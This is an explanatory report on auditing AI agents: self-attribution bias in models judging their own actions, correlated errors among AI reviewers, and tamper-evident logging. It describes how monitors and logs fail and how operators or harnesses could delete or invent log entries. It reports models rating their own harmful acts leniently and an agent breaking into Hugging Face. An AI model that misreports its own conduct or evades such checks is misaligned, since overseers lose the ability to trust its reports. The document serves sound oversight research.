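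To measure the bias, the firm would have to let the agent work, collect what it produced, and have the model rate each item twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one. This takes more effort than reusing a test set, but nobody needs to know the correct answers, because the bias is the difference between the two ratings.

OpenAI's confessions have the format that this research warns about, because the model assesses its own answer in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues mention them as an example. Confessions can still reveal hidden failings, but when a model admits to a breach and calls it minor, that judgment may reflect the format more than the severity of the breach.

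### Preference for one's own answers

Researchers studying biased self-assessment first tested whether a model comparing several texts favours the one it wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models rated their own texts above other texts even where human readers saw no difference in quality. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference was. Khullar and colleagues summarise another explanation, which Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered the same year: models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own writing is the most predictable to them.

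Neither explanation accounts for the results on agents. Khullar and colleagues compared two ratings of the same patch, so its style and predictability were identical and only its position in the conversation changed. An agent with no preference for its own style could still be lenient about an email it had sent.

A model's assigned identity can also affect its preferences, even when it has none of its own text to recognise. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers got one model to identify itself as another, and it then favoured the assigned identity. The effect extended to evaluations of job candidates and security software proposals. An operator that gives its agent a product name in the system prompt might influence how the agent judges that product, but the experiments did not test this.

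Some self-preference is correct, because good models write good answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, knowledge and programming tasks with known solutions. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told which model had written each answer. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

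The two percentages are compatible because a strong model's own answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a model and a rival disagree on 100 problems, and the model is right on 96 of them. If it always chose its own answer, its preference would be justified 96% of the time, and it would also endorse all four of its mistakes. That is a good result for someone choosing between models, but an auditor is mostly interested in the four mistakes.

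Later studies have tried to control for quality. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher when not told whose they were. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. No overall self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on difficult questions.

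Models still favor their own work in some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models both held and judged medical conversations. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than the other judges did. Anthropic's Opus was an exception, because it scored its own work more harshly than the outside judges did, even though the share of competing conversations it ranked below its own rose from 51.6% to 88.4% as its conversations improved. How often a model chooses its own work is therefore a poor measure of bias unless others have judged the same material.

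### Starting a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues suggest that the harness copy the transcript and the action into the user's turn of a new conversation and ask for a rating there. They say this makes the failures they found relatively easy to avoid. Developers have a reason to ask in the existing conversation instead, because a follow-up question is easier to implement and can reuse computation that the provider has already done for the agent.

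If the harness passes only the agent's summary into the new conversation, the model will judge that summary, with whatever errors it contains. The new conversation also needs any permission the lawyer gave along the way. Otherwise, a reviewer might flag an email that the client had expressly approved.

There is little direct evidence on how much reviewing in a new session helps. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a new session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. On a score that also penalises false alarms, the new session was slightly ahead (28.6% against 27.1%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The new session scored clearly better than a second review in the original session, which scored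 21.7%.

The study is weak. Song has no raw model outputs and excluded one run whose records could not be verified. Including that run would have made the advantage over a single review statistically significant. The study may also be a poor test of self-attribution bias, because Song planted the errors and so they were not the model's own. The results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that leniency is often weak in that case. The study does suggest that a new session can leave most errors undetected.

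The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning before answering reduces the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before judging the security of code and found no consistent improvement, though they tested only one model and one task. Tsui, however, found that models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none, and Chen and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The results may differ because a model can redo a maths problem and get a different number, but has nothing to recalculate when judging whether an email was too risky.

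Their work has other limits. The tasks were simple, and the researchers did not study long sessions in which the harness condenses the earlier steps. There, a model would rate its own account of an action, and nobody knows whether that strengthens or weakens the bias. They also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. Models seldom do anything extremely harmful on their own, so the most worrying reversals come from situations that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

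### When the model misreads the rule twice

A new conversation can't help if the model has misunderstood the rule. Suppose the law firm requires its agent to remove identifying details before it sends a case to an outside expert. The agent deletes the client's name, address and telephone number, but doesn't delete the fact that she was the headteacher of the only school in a named village and lost her job in March. Anyone with a search engine could identify her, but the agent took "identifying details" to mean names and contact details.

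When a lawyer asks the agent whether it followed the rule, it looks for names and contact details, finds none, and answers yes. The same model in a new conversation would probably give the same answer, even with no stake in the earlier decision and no stylistic reason to favor it. It would apply the same wrong definition to the same text, and the agreement between the two reviews would look reassuring.

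Invented risk ratings show how to tell the two problems apart:

| Problem | Original conversation | New conversation | New conversation, rule explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards its own act | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Misread rule | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Moving the email to a new conversation is enough to change the rating if the model is lenient toward its own past decisions, but if it has misread the rule, the rating changes only when somebody explains that a combination of facts can identify a person as surely as a name. Both problems can occur together, and then each remedy would recover only part of the difference.

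Tsui's results suggest that models often miss their own mistakes even when the mistakes are presented as someone else's. Besides planting errors, he tested models on mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as coming from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or something other than where the mistakes appeared may have prevented a correction. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a new conversation would have left most of the mistakes uncorrected.

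In the study by Chen and colleagues, judges saw two answers in a new prompt that didn't name who wrote them, and the strongest judge still chose its own wrong solution 86% of the time. Repeated error may also explain part of this result, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. A model that has made a mistake in a calculation may make the same mistake again while checking, and it will then judge the wrong solution correct, whoever wrote it.

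A model's misreading of a rule is easier to find using examples with known answers. A lawyer who understands the rule could write twenty short case summaries, ten of which reveal the client through her job, her village or the date of an event, and see which ones the model passes. Because the examples are fixed, this test may miss leniency. Comparing an agent's ratings in two conversations misses a misread rule, so a firm that relies on a model to review its own data handling would need to run both tests. Giving the review to a different model could also expose the misreading, if the second model doesn't share it.

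## Is a check by a second AI model independent?

The law firm could have a different model read the agent's emails after each task. The second model did not make the agent's decisions, so self-attribution bias should not affect its ratings. It might still overlook whatever the agent overlooked. If both models count only names and telephone numbers as "identifying details", both will pass the summary about the village headteacher. If both open attachments with a tool that cuts long files short, both will miss the bank details on page 40. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault in something that two checks share defeats both.

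Independence in this sense is a matter of degree. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) calculate its effects with a model from reliability engineering, which is used to estimate how much a backup adds if the same event can disable both it and the original.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose an agent misses a fraction p_A of all faults and a reviewer misses a fraction p_B. If their misses are unrelated, the fraction missed by both is p_A × p_B. For example, if each misses one fault in ten, both miss the same fault one time in a hundred. If they tend to miss the same faults, that fraction is higher, and the correlation ρ measures how much higher.

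To derive the formula, write down a 1 for every fault a checker misses and a 0 for every fault it catches. The agent's list has an average of p_A and a standard deviation of √(p_A(1 − p_A)), and the reviewer's list follows the same pattern. The covariance of the two lists is the share of faults that both miss, minus p_A p_B. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

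P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

If both checkers have the same miss rate p, this becomes

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If ρ = 0, the misses are unrelated, and the probability that the agent and the reviewer both miss a problem is p². If ρ = 1, that probability is p, so the reviewer catches nothing the agent missed. In between, the reviewer catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the agent's misses.

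If an agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100, and a fully independent reviewer catches 90 of those. For less independent reviewers, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a share of each checker's misses has a common cause. If that share is 46%, both checkers miss the same 46 faults. Each also misses 54 of the other 954 faults, or 5.7%, so the reviewer misses about 3 of the agent's remaining 54 misses and catches about 51.

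| Reviewer | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Agent's 100 misses: caught | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0% | 90 | 10 |
| Other vendors' models plus a rule-checking program | 5% | 86 | 14 |
| Another vendor's model | 46% | 51 | 49 |
| Different version, shared tools | 70% | 29 | 71 |
| Same model family and version | 90% | 10 | 90 |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% and 70% shares themselves. They converted the 46% from a study of models answering questions about pairs of sentences, and took the 5% from the top of the range that an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, expects for diverse electronic systems. None of the shares comes from measuring audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the resulting catch rates as predictions for any real system. The formula is sound for any two checkers, but the catch rates in the table are only as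 accurate as the shares used to calculate them.

### Nine models, two votes

If one reviewer shares too many misses with the agent, a firm might add several more. The benefit depends on the same correlation. The average verdict of n independent reviewers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so it becomes steadier as the panel grows. If every pair of reviewers has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel's average is then only as steady as that of a smaller, independent panel, whose size is the effective number of reviewers:

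n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers amount to fewer than two independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

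The majority verdict of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most human readers isn't always mistaken. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of readers agreed.

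The effective number measures how steady a panel's average is, not how many faults would escape every reviewer. Under the assumptions behind the table, 46 of the 1,000 faults have a common cause and escape however many similar reviewers the firm adds. Ghanem and Al-Bander report an objection by Taiko Toeda, who repeated their calculations, that faults might instead differ in difficulty, with every reviewer having some chance of catching even the hard ones. This assumption fits the same miss rate and the same correlation between any two reviewers, but only about 9 of the 1,000 faults would then escape nine reviewers. Data on pairs of reviewers can't show which assumption is right. To find out, somebody would have to give the same known faults to three or more reviewers and see how quickly the number of escapes falls as reviewers are added.

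### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

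Models from the same company agreed slightly more on their errors than models from different companies. After allowing for accuracy and other differences, the increase was about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60.

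These measurements suggest that the table's gap between 10 and 51 is too large. At a miss rate of 0.10, Kohli's averages imply that a reviewer from the same family would catch about 51 of the agent's 100 misses and one from another family about 55. The Claude and Gemini pair would catch only 36. However, Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander's 90% is for a reviewer with the same version, instructions and tools as the agent. Such a reviewer may well share more misses than Kohli's pairs did. A firm whose reviewer is already a smaller model from the same company as the agent would probably gain less by changing vendor than the table suggests.

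Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Among the study's six leading models, the average error correlation between models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

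Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more similar errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, using the errors of smaller models as the measure, and the correlation hardly changed on the same set of comparisons. This suggests that the similarity does not arise simply because strong models all fail the hardest questions and get the rest right. The researchers could not identify the cause.

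The errors of small, openly available models such as Llama-3.1-8B correlated much less with those of the leading models, at 0.07 on average. But the small models chose wrongly in 34% of the comparisons, and the leading models in only 11%. In 100 comparisons, a leading model would therefore make about 11 errors. According to the general formula, a small model would contradict about 6 of them, as would a leading model from another provider. But the small model would also contradict about 29 of the 89 correct judgements, compared with about 6 for the other leading model.

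Besides wasting a lawyer's time, such false alarms can raise the share of improper emails among those the firm sends. Suppose 900 proper emails and 10 improper ones have passed a first check. If a second check misses the same 10 and holds back 90 of the proper ones, the improper share of the emails sent rises from 1.1% to 1.2%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves out false alarms.

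All these studies had models answer questions or choose between answers. Fewer have tested one model reviewing another's work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) surveyed research on AI code review and found no study that directly measured which defects a generating model and a reviewing model both miss when they have no other information to work from. A later experiment, Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), comes closer. It reused the planted errors from his earlier study, in documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

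Using a different model therefore helped, but perhaps because that model was a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.4 was the strongest outside model in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song has no raw outputs for Claude's reviews, as in the earlier study.

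### Separately written programs

Engineers faced the same question decades before language models, with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a voting rule chooses among the outputs. Its promised reliability depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a missile-launch program written by students at two universities. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

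Supporters of the method criticized the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misdescribed their work, and stressed that they had examined only the statistical independence of failures. A method can still be useful even if failures are not fully independent.

Both findings hold for coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents running 23 models and collected 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to particularly difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having the programs vote in groups of three still reduced average failures per million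 cases from 387 to 131.

For the law firm, the unclear specification is the phrase "identifying details". Different models can get it wrong without sharing any software, for the same reason that students at two universities got the same geometry wrong. This also limits the common-cause model, because two checkers that share no components would still tend to miss the same cases if some cases are hard for everyone.

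### What another vendor, a program or a person changes

A model from another vendor has different parameters and usually runs on a different provider's servers. But it may have learned from much of the same text, and in the law firm it would read the same instructions and emails as the agent. The brand is also a poor guide to how different a model is. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors by compressing models' answers to open-ended questions and measuring how many patterns they had in common. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar patterns had about half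 as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the answers' meaning was almost no help in predicting shared errors.

A firm could also measure the correlation directly, using cases with known faults. Suppose it writes 200 emails that each break a rule, and the agent and the proposed reviewer each miss 40. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 8 of the same emails. If both miss 24 of the same emails, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, and the reviewer catches only 16 of the agent's 40 misses. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, but it would apply to the firm's own rules and the two models it plans to use. The reviewer should also reach its verdict before seeing the agent's. Song describes an earlier pilot in which models that could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them.

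A fixed rule-checking program uses no AI model, so there is no shared model. For the law firm, it might compare the recipient of every email with a list of approved addresses and stop any message that doesn't match. The program gives the same result every time, and an outsider can rerun it on another machine. Training data and persuasive wording in an email can't affect its result. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want important checks to include such a program where possible, instead of relying on more and more models.

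The program can still share the data path, the tools and connections that deliver the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that ran fixed checks on 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of the 82, reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its software's limit. If the law firm's harness cuts attachments short before passing them on, the program will check the beginning of each file and approve the rest unseen.

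A program can also contain the same mistake as the agent's instructions, especially if the same person wrote both. If that person thought only of names and telephone numbers, the program will pass the headteacher's summary every time. Recognising that her job and village identify her takes judgement that is hard to put into a fixed rule, and a program checks only what its author put into it. The 86 in the table therefore needs care. The program settles the faults it covers, but for the others Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that using models from several vendors reduces the common-cause share to 5%. If the share stays at the 46% borrowed from Kohli, the reviewer catches 51 of the agent's misses, the same number as without the program.

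A person who redoes the check shares no model or software with the agent, and a lawyer who knows the village may recognise the headteacher at once. People share some mistakes with each other, but apparently fewer than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human readers of the sentence pairs provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though this estimate treats the readers as interchangeable. Kohli did not measure how closely people's errors match those of models, which matters here because cases that are hard for the agent may also be hard for the lawyer checking it.

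This helps only if she repeats the check herself. If she just reads the second model's verdict and clicks "agree", she adds little. Even if she reads every email, she may be using the firm's mistaken definition of "external" or the same shortened attachments as the agent and the program.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of reviewer. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voted on whether to approve risky proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence, but 22.9% when they had independent sources. The lawyer would therefore do better to open sent messages on the mail server than to read the harness's copies, even if she only has time to check a few.

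## What does a log prove, and who has to write it?

An agent's log is usually an ordinary file that the harness writes on the operator's machine. Anyone who can open the file can change it, including the people whose conduct an auditor wants to examine. Tamper-evident logs make such changes detectable. To see how far that protection goes, suppose the law firm's harness has recorded three events. At 09:01 the agent opened a client's statement, at 09:03 it mistakenly emailed a summary to a private address, and at 09:05 it emailed the same summary to the barrister.

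### Fingerprints, chains and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with that hash. If a colleague changes one letter of the 09:03 entry, the new hash looks nothing like the old one.

Storing a hash beside each log entry reveals accidental changes, such as those caused by a damaged disk. It does little to reveal deliberate ones, because whoever edits an entry can compute a new hash for it. It can't reveal deletions either, since the remaining entries still match their own hashes.

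A hash chain links the entries. The harness computes each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

An auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning. If somebody has edited entry 1, the auditor gets a different h₁, and therefore a different h₂ and h₃. Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, also produces hashes that don't match the stored ones. The auditor can't detect entries cut off the end unless somebody still holds a later hash.

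Nothing in the chain is secret, so an intruder who gains access to the file can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. To make this harder, the operator digitally signs the latest hash with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. An intruder without the private key can still recompute the hashes but can't sign the new latest hash.

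### How an operator can remove an entry

The operator does have the private key, and it may also have a reason to hide the 09:03 email. It can delete the entry, recompute the last hash and sign the new chain. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), the two versions look like this:

| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash after the operator drops entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:01 Opened the client's statement | 7c1e | 7c1e |
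| 09:03 Emailed the summary to a private address | b04f | – |
| 09:05 Emailed the summary to the barrister | e93a | 52d8 |
| Number of entries | 3 | 2 |

An auditor who receives only the second version will find nothing wrong with it, because each hash follows correctly from the one before and the signature is genuine. *Halo-record*, a Help Net Security article about a logging tool for agents, points out that an operator could remove a whole day this way and still have a consistent chain.

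An auditor can detect the deletion only if somebody outside the operator's control kept something from the original log. At regular intervals, a witness stores the number of entries and the latest hash, here 3 and e93a. The log may have thousands of entries by the time the auditor arrives, but she can use the stored count to recompute the chain as far as entry 3 and compare the result with e93a. After the deletion, the hash at that point is different, whatever the operator has put in the gap.

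The witness has to be someone the client has reason to trust. According to Help Net Security, a witness run by the operator proves the log's integrity only to the operator, not to its customer. The witness also has to collect hashes often enough. If it collects one every hour, on the hour, the operator has until 10:00 to remove a 09:03 email from the log without leaving a trace.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have falsified it unnoticed. In their scheme, a log that the provider controls can expose changes by the agent, but not by the operator or the provider. Adding signatures and an outside witness also exposes later rewriting by the operator or provider. It doesn't expose an entry that the provider invented before the entry's hash reached the witness. For that, Ghanem and Al-Bander would require remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code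 is running.

### Merkle trees and the choice of witness

Checking a long chain entry by entry is slow and requires the auditor to see every entry. A Merkle tree lets her check one entry without seeing the others. With four entries, the logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results together to get the root. The witness stores the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator gives the auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the stored one. For a batch of 1,000 entries, she needs only ten hashes besides the entry.

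A client could use this to check an email about her own case without seeing anything about the firm's other clients. But the proof covers only the entries the operator chooses to show her. If the operator shows her the email to the barrister and withholds the one to the private address, her check will still succeed.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these parts in a working logger for agents. The logger chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, links each batch to the previous one, and publishes the resulting hash on a public blockchain, which acts as the witness. In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every case where the operator showed different histories to different people. It typically added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events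 cost $2.30 with batches of 100.

Cost is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from using a witness, and many firms wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for audits inside one organisation. Two companies that agree on an auditor beforehand may find a timestamping service or a shared public log cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

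Any witness holds only fingerprints, and nobody can reconstruct a lost log from those, so the operator has to keep the log and be willing to hand it over. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, the tool in Help Net Security's article, reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took about 17,600 actions. He says investigators could retrieve only some of its logs afterward. A witness could have shown how many entries were missing, but not what they contained.

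Halo-record is a small open-source package that runs inside the agent's software and writes one chained line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values, to limit how much client data the log duplicates. Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors adopt it because "it closes deals", although most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he stands to profit if people think they need one. The three-entry example shows that his argument for a witness is still sound.

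Neither tool can show that every event reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't a goal of their system. They also say that once an intruder controls the machine, the system can protect older entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

### Accesses that Copilot did not log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a company's files, had a gap of this kind in its audit log. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found it in July 2025 while trying to trigger log entries to test his own product, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had accessed it, but the access was missing when Korman asked for a summary that didn't include a link to the file.

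An employee about to join a competitor could have used this flaw in Copilot to read files without the log recording it. Korman says it could also happen by accident, which is how he noticed it, so companies with no dishonest employees may have incomplete logs too. Korman calls the log empty, heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry, and Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) refers to missing file data. The log may therefore have shown that somebody used Copilot, but not which file it read.

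Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and planned a full fix for 17 August 2025. Korman says Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case as an incident but reports that no specific harm had come to light. Harm would have been hard to find, though, because the accesses were missing from the log.

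A hash chain, a signature and a witness would all have confirmed that nobody had altered Copilot's log, because the missing accesses were never recorded in it. A separate record from the file store might have exposed them, but Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, Microsoft by design records this only in Copilot's own entry, not as an ordinary access by the user. Korman thinks this is right, because the user didn't open the file directly, but it left customers with no second entry in the audit log to compare with Copilot's.

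A few weeks later, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found gaps in the logging of Copilot Studio, a related product that companies use to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that they took the administrative actions Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, performed them on a test agent, and searched the log 24 hours later. Four kinds of entry were missing. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off the logging of its conversations, shared it with other users and published the new version without any of this being logged. Outsiders could then have questioned the agent about internal data, and the security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations.

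Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November the researchers repeated the test, and two of the four were missing again or appeared only sometimes. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce the problem.

Pistachio and Datadog both sell security products and benefit from publicity about such gaps, but Microsoft's fixes support their main findings. Any customer can also use their method by having its agent open a harmless test file, send a test email and change a setting, then checking whether each action appears in the log. The test covers only the actions the customer thought of, as it phrased them, on that day, and few people would have thought to ask Copilot for a summary without a link.

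### Records that only the harness writes

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the record of it. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that the software only adds to, one of them with a checksum that the software computes itself. The other thirteen had no such log.

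Language models read the source code of the sixteen frameworks and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. Models from two vendors agreed that none of the frameworks passed, and they gave the same exact verdict on fifteen of them. People checked other properties of the frameworks but not this one, so the finding depends on the models and on quotations that anyone can look up. It applies to the software as published, and a firm running any of these frameworks could add an outside record of its own. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

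The researchers then tested whether a hash chain detects a false record written by the harness itself. They added a chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and modified the harness to falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a claim, which the model had never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This result was inevitable given how a chain works, but a firm that advertises a "tamper-proof" log may not have told its customers that the chain can't detect what the harness omits or makes up.

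Another harness lost material without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, or includes an unrecognised argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again. The saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 runs lost at least one call this way, and in total 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing from the saved records.

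The records left out what the agent had tried to do, but nothing it had done to a file, because SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls. If the law firm's harness worked like this, and the agent tried to send two emails at once, one of them to an outsider, the log might show only the proper email that followed. An auditor investigating whether the agent tends to disclose client data would want to know about the attempt to email the outsider.

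Such losses were uncommon outside SWE-agent. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A firm that uses a different harness may have an accurate log, but it can't confirm this by reading the log, because the faulty records looked as complete and orderly as the others.

### Can a careful reader find the changes?

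An experienced investigator might hope to notice when something in a record doesn't fit. To test this, Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks, each for at most seven minutes. They gave the records to three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and to human volunteers.

The models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs when they were given the record, the original test failure and the final changes to the code. When they were given only the final code, none named it in more than 17% of runs.

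The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. For every answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether each passage rested on more than the agent's own words. Sonnet 5 said this of 87% of its quotations, and a mechanical check confirmed it for 69%. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The check was lenient because it counted any tool output in the record as support, even though the harness itself had put it there. A model that summarises a log for an auditor might therefore describe a conclusion as well supported when it comes from the agent's closing message.

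For the main test, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records by removing a passage, rewriting one, or adding one describing something that never happened. They refined the method until a model that saw both versions side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Each reader then judged copies without seeing the other version.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
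|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five of the clean records. Sonnet 5 distinguished altered records from clean ones best, but its flags would still be hard to use. If someone altered ten of a firm's 1,000 records, Sonnet 5 would, at these rates, flag about five of the ten and about 50 clean ones, so roughly one flag in eleven would be right. Gemini would flag eight or nine of the ten, along with more than 400 clean records.

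The human volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers at their university, and professional investigators might do better. But each record covered only a few minutes of work, and an investigator with several days of an agent's activity has far more text in which to overlook a change.

Omissions were especially hard to find. When asked directly whether the records from the modified aider were faithful, Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones, which isn't a meaningful difference. It flagged all 14 with the invented sentence about passing tests, probably because those records contained no output from such tests. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

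### A second record outside the harness

A harness can write anything in its log, but to get anything done it has to exchange text with the model and act on its environment, for example by starting programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues recorded both the exchanges and the actions. A proxy, a program that passes messages between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply. Monitoring software recorded every program the harness started and every file it changed. The researchers chained this independent record and had a public service timestamp it. In the strictest tests, the harness could not write to the record, and its only network connection ran through the proxy.

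A program then compares the two records piece by piece, where a piece is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool's output. It makes the comparison in both directions:

- A piece that is in the independent record but not in the harness's log is an omission. SWE-agent's lost calls came to light this way.
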